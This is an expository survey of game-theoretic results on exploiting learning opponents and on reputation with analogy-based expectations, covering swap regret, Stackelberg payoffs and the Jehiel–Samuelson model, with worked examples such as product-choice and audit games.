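Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a rule with no swap regret out of rules with no external regret. Hartline describes the construction. The learner runs one copy of a rule such as multiplicative weights for each of his actions, and each copy produces a mix of actions. There is always an overall mix such that choosing a copy with these probabilities, then drawing an action from that copy's mix, gives the same probabilities over actions, and the learner plays this overall mix. For example, if the first copy puts probability 0.7 on action 1 and the second puts probability 0.2 on it, he plays action 1 with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.

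After the round, the copy for action b receives every action's payoff, scaled by the probability with which he played b. It therefore learns mainly from rounds in which he was likely to play b, and its external regret measures what he would have gained by replacing b. The sum of the copies' external regrets is his total swap regret.

In the three-action game, the copy for Right has almost no data when he switches to Right. It then records rounds of B, in which Mid earns 1 and Right earns 0, so it soon recommends Mid, and she gets −2 instead of 2. His reply now depends on the order of her actions as well as their counts, and the history swap no longer works against him.

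With a careful choice of copies, the swap regret per round is at most 2h√(k_B ln k_B / N). This is √k_B times the bound for external regret, so a learner with ten actions needs ten times as many rounds to get the same guarantee.

### No weaker rule is safe in every game

A learner with high swap regret can still hold the patient player to her Stackelberg payoff in a particular game. In the product choice game, for example, the firm never earns more than 2.5 against customers who use fictitious play. But Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that for any rule with high swap regret, there is a game in which she can exploit it. If the learner's total swap regret against some sequence of payoffs is R, they construct a game in which she earns R/2 more than her Stackelberg payoff over the whole sequence.

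The construction sets her payoff in each cell to half of what he would gain there from his best replacement. If he best-replies to an announced mix, no replacement helps him, so her Stackelberg payoff is at most 0. If he has regrets, her payoff is half of them. In the audit game, his best replacement swaps cheating and honesty, and the construction gives the government these payoffs while leaving his unchanged.

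| | L (cheat) | R (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| **T (audit)** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **B (no audit)** | −2 | 2 |

The auditor's highest payoff from announcing a mixed strategy is 0, which it gets by auditing four times in five. The matched play earns it 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, half the learner's swap regret of 1.6.

Together with the cap, this result implies that a learning rule is safe in every two-player game of this kind if and only if it has no swap regret.

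### What the learner gives up

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare learning rules by their menus. A rule's menu is the set of long-run joint frequencies of both players' actions that the patient player can bring about against it. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, so in the long run it makes no difference to the patient player which of them the learner uses. No other rule does at least as well for the learner as these rules do against every possible patient player and clearly better against some. In some games, another rule does improve on multiplicative weights in this way.

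But infinitely many other rules also pass it, and some serve him better against particular opponents. For example, suppose that in the three-action game e is still 0.1, but he gets an extra 1 whenever she plays B, whatever he does, and she gets 0.1 instead of 0 for T against Left. The extra 1 doesn't affect his regrets. Her Stackelberg payoff is now 0.1, from always playing T, and he then gets 0.1 as well. If he has no swap regret, they end up with those payoffs. If he uses fictitious play instead, the plan from the table gives her 0.95 and him 0.5, and any plan that pays her at least as much leaves him with more than 0.4. He gains from letting her mislead him because that makes B worth playing for her. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Guruganesh and others that found the same effect in contracts between a principal and an agent. They also suggest that a learner with a good guess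 about her payoffs start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would suit him.

A learner who protects himself in this way also gives up the chance to lead. Suppose the government uses a rule with no swap regret too. If both keep to their rules, the taxpayer gets −0.8. If he instead commits to cheating slightly less than one time in five, the government learns not to audit and he averages nearly 0.8. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, report a general result by Brown and colleagues that two such rules can be best replies to each other only if the stage game has a pure equilibrium, which the audit game lacks.

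To lead, however, a player needs to know the payoffs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the choice of a learning rule as a game in which one player knows the payoffs and the other has only an imperfect signal of them. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets her Stackelberg payoff. But for some distributions over games, no equilibrium gives the less informed player his Stackelberg payoff on average. Either he never learns enough about the payoffs, or he could use what he learned only if his opponent kept to a rule that she would rather abandon.

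### Private information and several learners

The cap fails if the learner has private information, for example if he is a buyer who knows what an item is worth to him. Mansour and colleagues show that the patient player can then earn more than her Stackelberg payoff even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each of his possible types. Her Stackelberg payoff is the most she can get when all types best-reply to the same mix of her actions. Separate rules guarantee only that each action a type plays is a good reply to her mix over the rounds in which that type plays it. Those rounds can differ from type to type, so the types may be replying to different mixes.

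Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) show in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that low profile swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for a learning rule to cap the patient player's gain. This regret is low when the joint record of play can be split into parts, in each of which the patient player uses a single mix and the learner nearly best-replies to it. Computing the regret from a given record is NP-hard, but they construct a polynomial-time rule that keeps it low and limits the patient player's total gain over the Stackelberg payoff to the order of √(dN), where d measures the size of the game.

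Several independent learners can each have no swap regret and still be open to manipulation as a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner designs the rules to skim off their profits. Against a fixed policy, sellers who randomise independently produce independent actions. An owner who varies the policy over time can correlate their actions, and may earn more than under any fixed policy. Collina and colleagues construct learning rules that prevent this if all the sellers adopt them, but the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time learning rules can give the sellers both this joint protection and low external regret in every game.

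## Opponents who know each type's average behaviour: beliefs and play

A customer who uses fictitious play looks only at the record of the firm he faces. A fully Bayesian customer compares that record with how each possible type of firm would behave, so he has to know how each type acts after every possible history. The opponents in Jehiel and Samuelson's main model fall between the two. They have a list of types and use Bayes' rule to judge which one they face, but they know only how often each type takes each action on average. They reason as if each type chose its actions with those same probabilities in every round.

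Opponents expect each type to play its average behaviour in every period, which is correct for the commitment types. The strategic type, the ordinary player who maximises her payoff, adapts her play to her record, so opponents are right about her average but usually wrong about her next action. She knows how they reason and plans accordingly.

### The equilibrium

The idea behind the model goes back to *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, in which Jehiel assumed that players group the situations in which others must act into analogy classes. Players learn only the average behaviour in each class and expect that average in every situation in the class. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, everyone best-replies to these expectations and the averages are correct. In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel extended the concept to players who are unsure which type they face, and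 connected it with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and neglect their circumstances. Jehiel and Samuelson's opponents commit this error in a pure form, because they put all the histories of a given type into one class.

Write α₀ for the probability of T that opponents attribute to the strategic type, and α₁, α₂ and so on for the probabilities with which the commitment types play T. An equilibrium has to meet three conditions. The opponent best-replies to the average of these probabilities, weighted by his current beliefs about her type. The strategic player best-replies to the opponents' behaviour. And α₀ has to equal the frequency with which she really plays T:

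α₀ = Σ P(h) · σ(h) / Σ P(h).

The sums run over all histories h. P(h) is the chance that a game with a strategic player reaches h, and σ(h) is the probability that she then plays T. This is the consistency condition. With δ read as the chance that the game continues, the game reaches round t, counting from zero, with probability δ^t, and the condition becomes

α₀ = (1 − δ) · Σ δ^t · (probability of T in round t).

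Suppose δ is 0.9 and strategic firms make low quality (T) in their first seven rounds and high quality (B) in every later round. Their average is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent low quality. A customer who meets such a firm in round 50 still expects low quality with 52 per cent probability, although the firm will certainly make high quality. If δ were 0.99, the same behaviour would average only 7 per cent low quality, because far more of the rounds played would come after the seventh.

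The condition can be understood as the result of learning. Different people play the whole repeated game again and again, and after each game someone adds the frequencies of its actions to a record for that type of player, which new players consult. Once the record has settled, opponents who believe it give the strategic player reason to act in a way that leaves it unchanged. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, explains the weights P(h) in these terms. Situations that arise often add more entries to the record and dominate the average, so players extrapolate from common situations to rare ones.

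### From counts to a boundary

An opponent who treats each type's actions as independent draws needs only the counts. After n_T plays of T and n_B plays of B, his belief in type k is proportional to

μ_k · α_k^(n_T) · (1 − α_k)^(n_B),

where μ_k is the prior. His forecast, the probability he gives to T in the next round, is the average of the α's under these beliefs.

If the opponent considers types with different α's possible, each play of T raises his forecast and each play of B lowers it. A play of T multiplies each type's weight by that type's α, so the new forecast is the average of α² divided by the average of α. This is larger than the old forecast, the average of α, because the average of a square is larger than the square of the average when the α's differ. The same reasoning shows that a play of B lowers the forecast. So for each number of T's, n_T, there is a threshold number of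 B's above which he plays L and below which he plays R, and this threshold rises with n_T. If all the α's lie on the same side of p*, the indifference frequency, there is no threshold, because he gives the same reply whatever he sees.

With a single commitment type, the boundary is a straight line. The opponent is indifferent at one critical reputation μ*, which solves

μ* · α₁ + (1 − μ*) · α₀ = p*.

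Each T multiplies the odds that she is strategic by α₀/α₁, and each B multiplies them by (1 − α₀)/(1 − α₁). The number of B's that exactly offset one T, which is the slope of the line, is therefore

ln(α₀/α₁) / ln((1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀)).

In the worked example of Bayes' rule near the start, the commitment type has a prior of 10 per cent and makes low quality one time in ten, while customers expect an ordinary firm to make low quality six times in ten. Each bad product multiplies the odds that the firm is ordinary by 6, and each good one divides them by 2.25. The boundary's slope is therefore ln 6 / ln 2.25, or about 2.21, which is the number of good products needed to offset one bad one. The firm reaches the critical reputation of 20 per cent after one good product, so the boundary is 1 + 2.21 · n_T.

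| Low-quality products so far | High-quality products that leave him indifferent | The same under fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 23.1 | 10 |

These customers are much stricter than those who use fictitious play. They use the firm's products to judge whether it is reliable or strategic, and they distrust strategic firms, whose records show more bad products than good. So the firm must do more than keep its own average of good products above one half to earn their trust.

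### Why the firm starts by spending its reputation

The history-swapping argument used to find the firm's best plan against fictitious play applies whenever the opponent counts actions and the boundary rises. So a sufficiently patient firm again produces low quality as often as it can without making customers switch to the generic product. In the example, that is about one bad product for every 2.2 good ones, or 31 per cent. But the customers believe that strategic firms produce low quality 60 per cent of the time. This belief would not match the firm's record, so 0.6 can't be an equilibrium value of α₀ here.

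The same difficulty arises for any α₀ above p*. The slope of the line always lies between the ratio of B to T that the strategic type is supposed to play, which is 0.67 in the example, and the ratio that the commitment type plays, which is 9. To hold the customer at the line, the firm must therefore play T less often than α₀. Only the opening can raise its average frequency of T to α₀, so the firm must open with a run of bad products. A run of good ones would build its reputation but push the average even further below α₀. Jehiel and Samuelson call this opening the reputation-spending phase and the holding pattern that follows it the reputation-manipulation phase.

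α₀ also cannot be at or below p*. Customers would then think that every type makes high quality at least half the time, and they would keep buying custom whatever the firm did. A strategic firm would respond by always making low quality, so the average would be 1. α₀ cannot be exactly 1 either. If customers thought that strategic firms never make high quality, one good product would convince them that the firm was the commitment type, and no later run of bad products would change their minds. Any reasonably patient firm would therefore make one good product and then profit from that belief.

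The remaining possibility is that α₀ is slightly above one half. Customers buy custom from the first round only if 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × α₀ is at most 0.5, so α₀ can be at most about 0.544. It must be much closer to one half for the firm to be able to sell several bad products. At δ = 0.9, the consistency condition gives an α₀ of about 0.50005, and the game opens as follows.

| Round | Reputation before | Forecast of low quality | Play |
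|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.460 | TL |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.491 | TL |
| 3 | 0.44% | 0.498 | TL |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.4997 | TL |
| 5 | 0.018% | 0.49997 | BL |
| 6 | 0.032% | 0.49992 | BL |

The fifth customer still buys custom, although all four products so far have been bad. He sees only a 0.018 per cent chance that the firm is reliable rather than strategic. But strategic firms on record make bad products only slightly more than half the time, so even that small chance is just enough to keep his forecast of a bad product below 0.5. A fifth bad product would cut the firm's reputation to 0.004 per cent and lose the next customer. The firm therefore switches to good products, and from then on makes about 2.7 good products for every bad one.

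Jehiel and Samuelson explain that a firm can exploit even a small reputation because α₀ adjusts. If the prior is smaller, α₀ settles closer to p*, and customers will buy at a lower probability that the firm is reliable.

With a single commitment type, the opening phase also gets longer as the firm becomes more patient. Low quality averages about 27 per cent in the holding pattern but must average one half over the whole game, so the opening must make up about a third of all play, with each round weighted by the chance that the game reaches it. At δ = 0.99, this takes about 38 bad products in a row. For customers to tolerate this, α₀ must exceed one half by less than 10⁻²⁷, and no record of past sales could be that precise. The single-type game illustrates the consistency condition clearly, but it is a poor description of any market with patient firms.

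In other games, the phases differ because the strategic player prefers to match the opponent's replies. In the audit game and the zero-sum game, she lets the record cross the boundary and come back, as she did against fictitious play.

### Commitment types on both sides of p*

The firm can start by building a reputation if customers also consider a type that usually makes bad products. Suppose they give a 2 per cent chance to a reliable type that makes low quality one time in ten, and an 8 per cent chance to an unreliable type that does so nine times in ten. If strategic firms make low quality just under half the time on average, the first customer forecasts low quality with probability about 0.52 and buys generic. If the firm then makes one good product, the probability of the unreliable type falls from 8 to under 2 per cent, because that type rarely makes good products, and the probability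 of the reliable type rises from 2 to almost 4 per cent. The forecast drops to about 0.49, and the next customer buys custom.

Jehiel and Samuelson show that a patient player's opening depends on how the opponent would reply if he faced only the commitment types, in their prior proportions. She opens with B's if he would play R, and with T's if he would play L. In the example, the two commitment types together make low quality 74 per cent of the time, so he would buy generic, and the firm has to start with high quality.

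Suppose that customers would buy generic if only the commitment types were possible. The consistency condition again implies that α₀ is below p*. If α₀ were above p*, customers would buy generic at first, and a patient firm would persuade them to switch by making good products. In the holding pattern that follows, customers would be undecided only between the two types closest to p* on either side. The type below p* would be the reliable commitment type, and the type above would be the strategic type or a commitment type with an α lower than α₀. Keeping customers undecided between these two requires a frequency of bad products below α₀. Since the firm also starts with good products, its overall average would be below α₀, which violates the consistency condition. When α₀ is below p*, customers are instead undecided between the strategic type and an unreliable type, so the frequency of bad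 products in the holding pattern is above α₀. The good products at the start bring the overall average down to α₀.

Having types on both sides of p* also prevents the extremely long opening phase. For a given set of types and priors, the boundary depends on α₀ but not on δ. Whatever α₀ is, a limited run of T's makes opponents confident enough that they face the unreliable type to play R, and a limited run of B's has the opposite effect. The length of the opening phase therefore has an upper limit that holds at every discount factor. As δ tends to 1, the phase's share of play tends to zero and α₀ tends to p*. The single-type game had no such limit because only the strategic type was on the far side of p*, and it could be as close to p* as consistency required.

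### Why opponents stay uncertain

At any fixed δ, the strategic player's reputation never vanishes here, even though opponents see every action. It does eventually vanish in equilibria where opponents have correct beliefs and see only noisy signals of her actions. In the single-type example with δ = 0.9, the firm's reputation keeps moving between roughly 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for as long as the game lasts. The firm doesn't let its reputation fall further because customers would leave, and it makes another bad product rather than let its reputation rise above this range.

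More data doesn't help the customers, because neither of their hypotheses is true. They are trying to decide between a type that makes low quality half the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, while in the long run the firm does so 27 per cent of the time. The relative entropy between the truth and each hypothesis is the same, about 0.11 per round, so evidence never accumulates in favour of either one. The two are equal because the firm's best plan is to stay on the line along which both hypotheses fit its record equally well. A customer who added a third type with a frequency of 27 per cent would soon settle on it, but he has no reason to add it, because no past firm has an average like that over a typical lifetime.

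The opponent's doubt shrinks as patience increases and δ tends to 1. α₀ then approaches p*, and an ever smaller reputation is enough to keep him indifferent. In the limit, he is sure that she is strategic. Jehiel and Samuelson stress that this is a double limit, of beliefs late in the game as the game becomes longer.

A seller can alternate between building and spending reputation even when buyers understand every type's strategy. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) constructs such equilibria for sellers who differ in their private cost of high effort. During the learning phase, the seller's reputation depends only on the counts of past actions, as it does here, but in Pei's model the cycles end in finite time.

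### Taking one type for another

When beliefs are correct, a player can't expect to mislead others about her type. The probability they give to her true type may sometimes fall by chance, but it can't fall on average over her own play. Jehiel uses the example of an employer and a worker on probation to show how this changes when people know only each type's average behaviour.

The worker may be patient or impatient. After the probation period, the employer either leaves her alone or pays for tight control. Both types prefer to shirk when left alone, and both work when controlled. An employer who understood this would always choose control, but this one knows only each type's average effort over their whole employment.

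Suppose that probation lasts 20 periods and the job lasts another 200, that each type has a prior probability of one half, and that control costs 30 per cent of what full effort is worth to the employer. Impatient workers shirk throughout probation, the employer puts them under control, and they work for the next 200 periods. Their average effort is 200/220, or 91 per cent, which makes them look like the hard-working type. Patient workers work in 9 of the 20 probation periods. The employer then does not control them and they never work again, so their average effort is 4 per cent.

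The employer uses these averages to interpret what he sees on probation, and they lead him to misjudge both types. A patient worker works in nine of the 20 periods. That is far more than the patient type's average of 4 per cent, so he raises the probability that she is impatient from 50 to 88 per cent and leaves her alone. An impatient worker shirks in all 20 periods, as her type always does on probation, so he becomes almost certain that she is patient and controls her.

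The naive employer's averages are accurate, but they don't show that effort depends on whether he controls workers or leaves them alone. The average for impatient workers mostly reflects their behaviour under control, because they spend most of their working lives there. Jehiel adds that a few employers who understand the incentives can help the others. They put patient workers under control too, which raises the average effort on record for that type and forces patient workers to work harder on probation to pass for impatient ones. If there are too many such employers, patient workers stop pretending, and eventually the remaining naive employers believe that everyone works hard and leave all workers alone.

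### What the records must contain

The opponents need less information than in the standard reputation model. Jehiel notes that they don't need to know the other players' payoffs or how anyone else reasons. They need only the counts for the current firm. Jehiel and Samuelson argue that reviews and ratings services usually report average performance, while the exact stream of outcomes is hard to find.

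Averages by type are harder to obtain. When a game ends, someone has to find out the player's type and record her action frequencies under that type. Jehiel and Samuelson give the example of travel guides, which tell visitors that an airport has legitimate taxis that are good value and pirate taxis that are not. They admit that the assumption is less realistic in other markets.

In many equilibria, customers do not need the labels. If every strategic player ends up with nearly the same frequency, past records fall into clusters, one for each type. A customer can treat each cluster as a type and its size as the prior, and reason exactly as the model requires without knowing which cluster is the strategic one. This works only if games are long and there are commitment types on both sides of p*. In the single-type example with δ = 0.9, about a third of strategic firms disappear within four rounds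 and leave a record of only bad products, while the records of the longest-lived firms approach 27 per cent bad products. Customers are supposed to know the average, which is one half, but only about one record in six ends up within five percentage points of it, so the records form no clear cluster there. Labels are also necessary in equilibria where the strategic player sometimes settles on one frequency and sometimes on another, because customers must merge the two clusters into a single type.

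Jehiel leaves to future research whether a record would ever settle down. The single-type example gives some reason to doubt that it would. If customers put α₀ at 0.49, strategic firms would make only low-quality products, but at 0.51 the low-quality share would drop to 29 per cent. Either response pushes the recorded average back towards one half, but firms that entered at different times could behave very differently in the meantime, and it's possible that no single firm would ever play the equilibrium.

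Some customers would also gain by looking more closely. In the same example, nine firms in ten are strategic and open with four bad products, so a new firm's first product is bad with probability 0.91, not 0.46. The first customer's custom purchase is worth 0.27 to him on average, while a generic one would be worth 1.09. Anyone who kept a separate tally of first sales would notice the difference. *A Theory of Deception* assumes that people adopt the simplest theory compatible with what they know, which justifies the customers' beliefs only as long as nobody keeps such a tally.

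Jehiel gives three reasons why people might lump situations together: they receive only coarse statistics, they find some features more striking than others, or they simplify on purpose because they have too little data to learn about each situation separately. The first reason fits customers who rely on a ratings site. The third is less convincing here, since separating new from established firms would require only two averages per type. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes that most of the literature takes the analogy classes as given, but it judges them by the payoffs they bring to those who use them. By that standard, customers who buy from new firms have the most to gain from a finer classification.

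## Opponents who know each type's average behaviour: limit payoffs

The consistency condition determines what opponents believe about the strategic player, and it also limits what she can earn. A play of T gives her at most the larger of a and c, and a play of B at most the larger of b and d. Her discounted share of T has to equal α₀, the frequency that opponents attribute to her. So in any equilibrium, at any discount factor,

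her payoff ≤ α₀ · max{a, c} + (1 − α₀) · max{b, d}.

In the product choice game, the right-hand side is 2 + α₀. In the single-type example with δ = 0.9, α₀ was about 0.50005, so the firm can't average more than 2.50005.

If there are commitment types on both sides of p* and the strategic player keeps her opponent close to indifference, α₀ tends to p* as δ tends to 1. The upper bound on her payoff then tends to

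P* = p* · max{a, c} + (1 − p*) · max{b, d}.

She can reach this bound because, near the boundary, she can choose which reply she faces when she plays each action, as she could against fictitious play. P* is 2.5 in the product choice game, 4 in the audit game and 5.44 in the zero-sum game.

In the audit and zero-sum games, even the opening phase consists only of TL or only of BR, the two outcomes she wants. The government therefore gets 4 per round at any discount factor, and the player in the zero-sum game averages 5 + 2α₀, apart from rounds in which the opponent is exactly indifferent. By contrast, a firm that has to start by offering high-quality products to customers who buy generic gets 0 from each of those customers, and this loss disappears only in the limit.

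### Opponents who expect T every time

The strategic player can play T forever instead of keeping the opponent undecided. He eventually replies with R, and she gets c. If she plays B forever, she gets b. Jehiel and Samuelson assume that c is greater than b, so playing T forever is better than playing B forever. The assumption loses no generality, because swapping the names of both players' actions exchanges b with c and a with d.

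If all strategic players choose T forever, α₀ is 1. A single B then proves to the opponent that he isn't facing a strategic player, and only the commitment types remain. Let α_L be the frequency of T for the commitment type closest to p* from below, and α_H for the closest from above. To keep the opponent undecided between these two types, she has to play T with the frequency q* at which both are equally likely to have produced her record:

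α_L^(q*) · (1 − α_L)^(1 − q*) = α_H^(q*) · (1 − α_H)^(1 − q*).

Taking logarithms gives

q* = ln((1 − α_L)/(1 − α_H)) / [ln((1 − α_L)/(1 − α_H)) + ln(α_H/α_L)].

Q* is given by the formula for P*, with q* in place of p*. If opponents expect strategic players always to play T, Q* is the most she can get in the limit by keeping them undecided.

### A game with two equilibria

Jehiel and Samuelson give an example in which her payoff depends on what opponents have come to expect.

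| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

T is her better action against either reply, and p* is 1/2. One commitment type plays T with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.51. P* is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4.

In the first equilibrium, strategic players always play T and get 3. Suppose one of them plays B, hoping for more. Her opponent then considers only the two commitment types, and he plays L as long as he gives the 0.01 type a probability of at least 2 per cent. But each T divides the odds on that type by 51, while each B only doubles them. She therefore needs about 5.6 B's to offset one T, which gives a q* of about 0.15. Q* is 6 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.85, or about 2.6, which is less than the 3 she gets in equilibrium.

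She can't get 4 by playing T half the time either. He would soon conclude from her record that she was the 0.51 type and would then always play R, so she would average 1.5.

She may still gain by deviating briefly at the start. If the two commitment types are equally likely, she can play B once for 0 and then T twice for 6 each before he goes back to R, which gives her 12 over three rounds instead of 9. Strategic players would then play T slightly less than 100% of the time, but the gain is limited to a few rounds and her limit payoff is still 3.

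In the second equilibrium, α₀ is just below 1/2. The opponent now expects a strategic player to play T slightly less than half the time, so a record with equal numbers of T's and B's looks to him like a strategic player's, and he plays L. She needs only about one B for each T to keep him undecided between the strategic type and the 0.51 type. Her limit payoff is then 4, more than she would get from playing T forever, so she plays T about half the time, as opponents expect.

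The opponents get 1 per round in the first equilibrium and 0.5 in the second. A single strategic player can't move from the first to the second, however patient she is, because her opponents learn α₀ from the records of many earlier strategic players and her game adds only one more record.

### The full classification

An equilibrium is pure if α₀ is 0 or 1, and otherwise mixed. When c is greater than b, strategic players play T forever in the pure equilibrium. Jehiel and Samuelson call an equilibrium unary if all strategic players end up with about the same frequency of T as δ tends to 1, and binary if they split between two frequencies.

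There are never more than two such frequencies. A patient player will either play T forever or keep her opponent undecided, and some players will choose one and some the other only if both give the same payoff. Playing T forever gives c, so a patient player's limit payoff in a binary equilibrium is always c. Jehiel and Samuelson find the following equilibria for sufficiently patient players.

| Order of the payoffs | Equilibria | Her limit payoff |
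|---|---|---|
| P* and Q* both below c | Pure | c |
| P* and Q* both above c | Unary mixed | P* |
| | Sometimes also binary | c |
| Q* < c < P* | Pure | c |
| | Unary mixed | P* |
| P* < c < Q* | Binary | c |

Her limit payoff is never more than the larger of c and P*, which is also what she gets in the limit against fictitious play. It can be less only if P* is above c and a pure or binary equilibrium exists. Both can hold only if T is her better action against either reply and she prefers TR to BL. In the product choice game, the firm prefers BL, in which it sells high-quality custom products, to TR. In the audit and zero-sum games, her better action depends on the reply. So in all three games, every equilibrium gives her P* in the limit, whatever the commitment types are, as long as there is at least one type on each side of p*.

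The example above becomes a game in the last row if her payoff from TR rises to 4.5 and the commitment types play T with probabilities 0.49 and 0.99. P* is still 4, so she would rather play T forever than keep opponents undecided while they expect T half the time. But if opponents expected T every time, she could keep them undecided between the two commitment types by playing T 85 per cent of the time, and earn about 5.4. So the game has neither a unary mixed equilibrium nor a pure one.

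In the binary equilibrium, about a third of strategic players always play T, and the rest play it 62.5 per cent of the time after an opening phase. The second group's average payoff is 6 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.375, which is also 4.5. Together, the two groups play T about 75 per cent of the time, which is the α₀ that opponents expect, although no individual strategic player plays it at that rate in the long run. With this α₀, a player must play T 62.5 per cent of the time to keep an opponent undecided between the strategic type and the 0.49 type.

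### More commitment types

In the game with two equilibria, the payoff of 3 remains possible because the commitment types are far apart. With one type at 0.01 and the other at 0.51, a player who wants her opponent to keep playing L has to offset each T with many B's. The table shows the effect of moving the lower type closer to p*.

| Lower commitment type | B's needed for each T | q* | Q* | Her limit payoff |
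|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 0.15 | 2.61 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.22 | 2.89 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 3.09 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 3.61 | 4 |
| 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4 |

The worse equilibrium disappears once Q* is above 3. Adding a type at 0.10 to the original two has the same effect as replacing the 0.01 type with it, because only the types closest to p* matter in the long run. This holds however improbable the new type is, but a smaller prior requires her to be more patient, because she needs longer to convince opponents that she might be this type.

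Binary equilibria with a payoff below P* disappear for a similar reason. Suppose a = 5, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, with p* = 1/2. P* is then 3, but a binary equilibrium would give her only 2. To earn that, the strategic players who don't always play T would have to play it a quarter of the time (5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 2). Such a low frequency keeps opponents undecided only if the nearest commitment type below p* plays T less than about 8 per cent of the time.

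Jehiel and Samuelson call a set of commitment types ε-rich if every interval of frequencies longer than ε contains at least one of them. As ε shrinks, α_L and α_H both approach p*, and so does q*, which lies between them. Q* therefore approaches P*. Unless P* equals c, P* and Q* are eventually on the same side of c, and only one kind of equilibrium is left. Her limit payoff is then the larger of c and P*, as it is against fictitious play.

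Opponents who compare her with a long list of types therefore do no better in the limit than opponents who expect her past frequency to continue. A longer list can make them worse off. In the example, adding the type at 0.10 removes the only equilibrium in which they get 1 per round.

### The guarantee from imitation

The strategic player can still imitate any commitment type, so she keeps at least the Levine–Fudenberg guarantee. The guarantee requires opponents to share the same conjecture about her, even if it is wrong, and here they do because they all take α₀ from the same public record. The explicit entropy bounds are also unchanged, since they depend only on the prior probability of the type she imitates.

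*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) argues that the guarantee can fail if opponents are even slightly wrong about the commitment types. In Vong's example, customers see only noisy signals of quality, such as reviews, and think that a committed firm would get good signals slightly more often than any firm really could. If reviews are right two times in three, as in the earlier example, Vong's upper bound on a patient firm's payoff is 1, no more than it would get without a reputation.

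This is hard to reconcile with the entropy argument, which implies that a small mistake about the commitment types lowers the guarantee only slightly. Suppose customers expect a committed firm to get good reviews 67.7 per cent of the time instead of 66.7. If the firm always makes high quality, this mistake adds only about 0.0002 per round to the bound on the customers' prediction error. A customer who buys generic must have an error of at least 0.057, so in the long run at most about 0.4 per cent of customers could buy generic, and the firm would still average about 1.99.

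### Two sources of extra payoff

P* is often higher than this guarantee, and Jehiel and Samuelson give two reasons. First, she can imitate a commitment type that doesn't exist. An opponent who can't decide between two types expects a mix of their behaviour, possibly one that neither type plays. With commitment types at 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the firm can lead a customer to expect low quality half the time. It then earns what it would if customers believed it was committed to an even mix.

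The other reason is that she can match her actions to her opponent's replies, as she could against fictitious play. He expects T with probability about p* in every round near the boundary, but she knows which reply he is about to choose.

The next table separates the two for some possible sets of commitment types. The third column is the payoff from imitating the best type on the list. The fourth is her payoff from a commitment arbitrarily close to p*, on whichever side suits her. Any further increase in the last column comes from matching.

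| Game | Commitment types | Best type on the list | Commitment near p* | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product choice | 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Audit | 0.7 and 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Zero-sum | 0.1 and 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.89 | 5.44 |
| Two equilibria | 0.01 and 0.51 | 2.04 | 4 | 4 |

In the product choice game, the whole difference comes from imitating a missing type. Bayesian customers would also let a patient firm get close to 2.5 if they considered enough different mixes possible. Analogical reasoning helps the firm because customers don't need to consider as many.

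Matching matters much more in the audit and zero-sum games. The payoffs of 3.2 and 3.89 are also her minmax payoffs, so even without a reputation she could secure them against any opponent. Adding commitment types brings the best type on the list closer to p*, which reduces the first source of extra payoff to nothing but leaves the gain from matching intact.

Pei explains why opponents with correct beliefs would prevent some of these gains. In Pei's model of sellers with different costs of effort, buyers correctly predict the seller's average action in every round, so the seller with the lowest cost, θ₁, can't get more than 1 − θ₁, her payoff from exerting effort for a buyer who trusts her. This cap doesn't apply against opponents who reason by analogy, because they are right only about the average over all rounds.

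The firm's payoff cap of 2 in the product choice game without commitment types fails for the same reason. The firm can now sell a custom product in a round when it is certain to make low quality.

### Larger games and less patient players

Jehiel and Samuelson prove the classification only for games in which each player has two actions. With more actions, the guarantee from imitation still holds, and they sketch how a player could exploit a cycle of best replies. They don't have a general formula for her payoff, because one player's best reply can depend on the other's action in many more ways.

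The classification also applies only to sufficiently patient players, and Jehiel and Samuelson don't say how patient a player has to be. They prove that an equilibrium exists at a fixed discount factor δ. Her payoff in it can't exceed the bound at the start of this section, but α₀ has to be worked out separately for each δ and each set of priors.

The patience she needs depends mainly on how long the opening phase lasts. Suppose that in the game with two equilibria, opponents expect T slightly less than half the time from strategic players, but the 0.51 type is common enough that they start by playing R. If they switch to L after ten B's, she gets 0 in each of those rounds and about 4 per round afterwards. Her payoff of 4δ¹⁰ is higher than the 3 from playing T forever only if δ is above about 0.972. If they switch after fifty, δ has to be above 0.994.

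## Buyers who see only how often each action was taken in the last K periods

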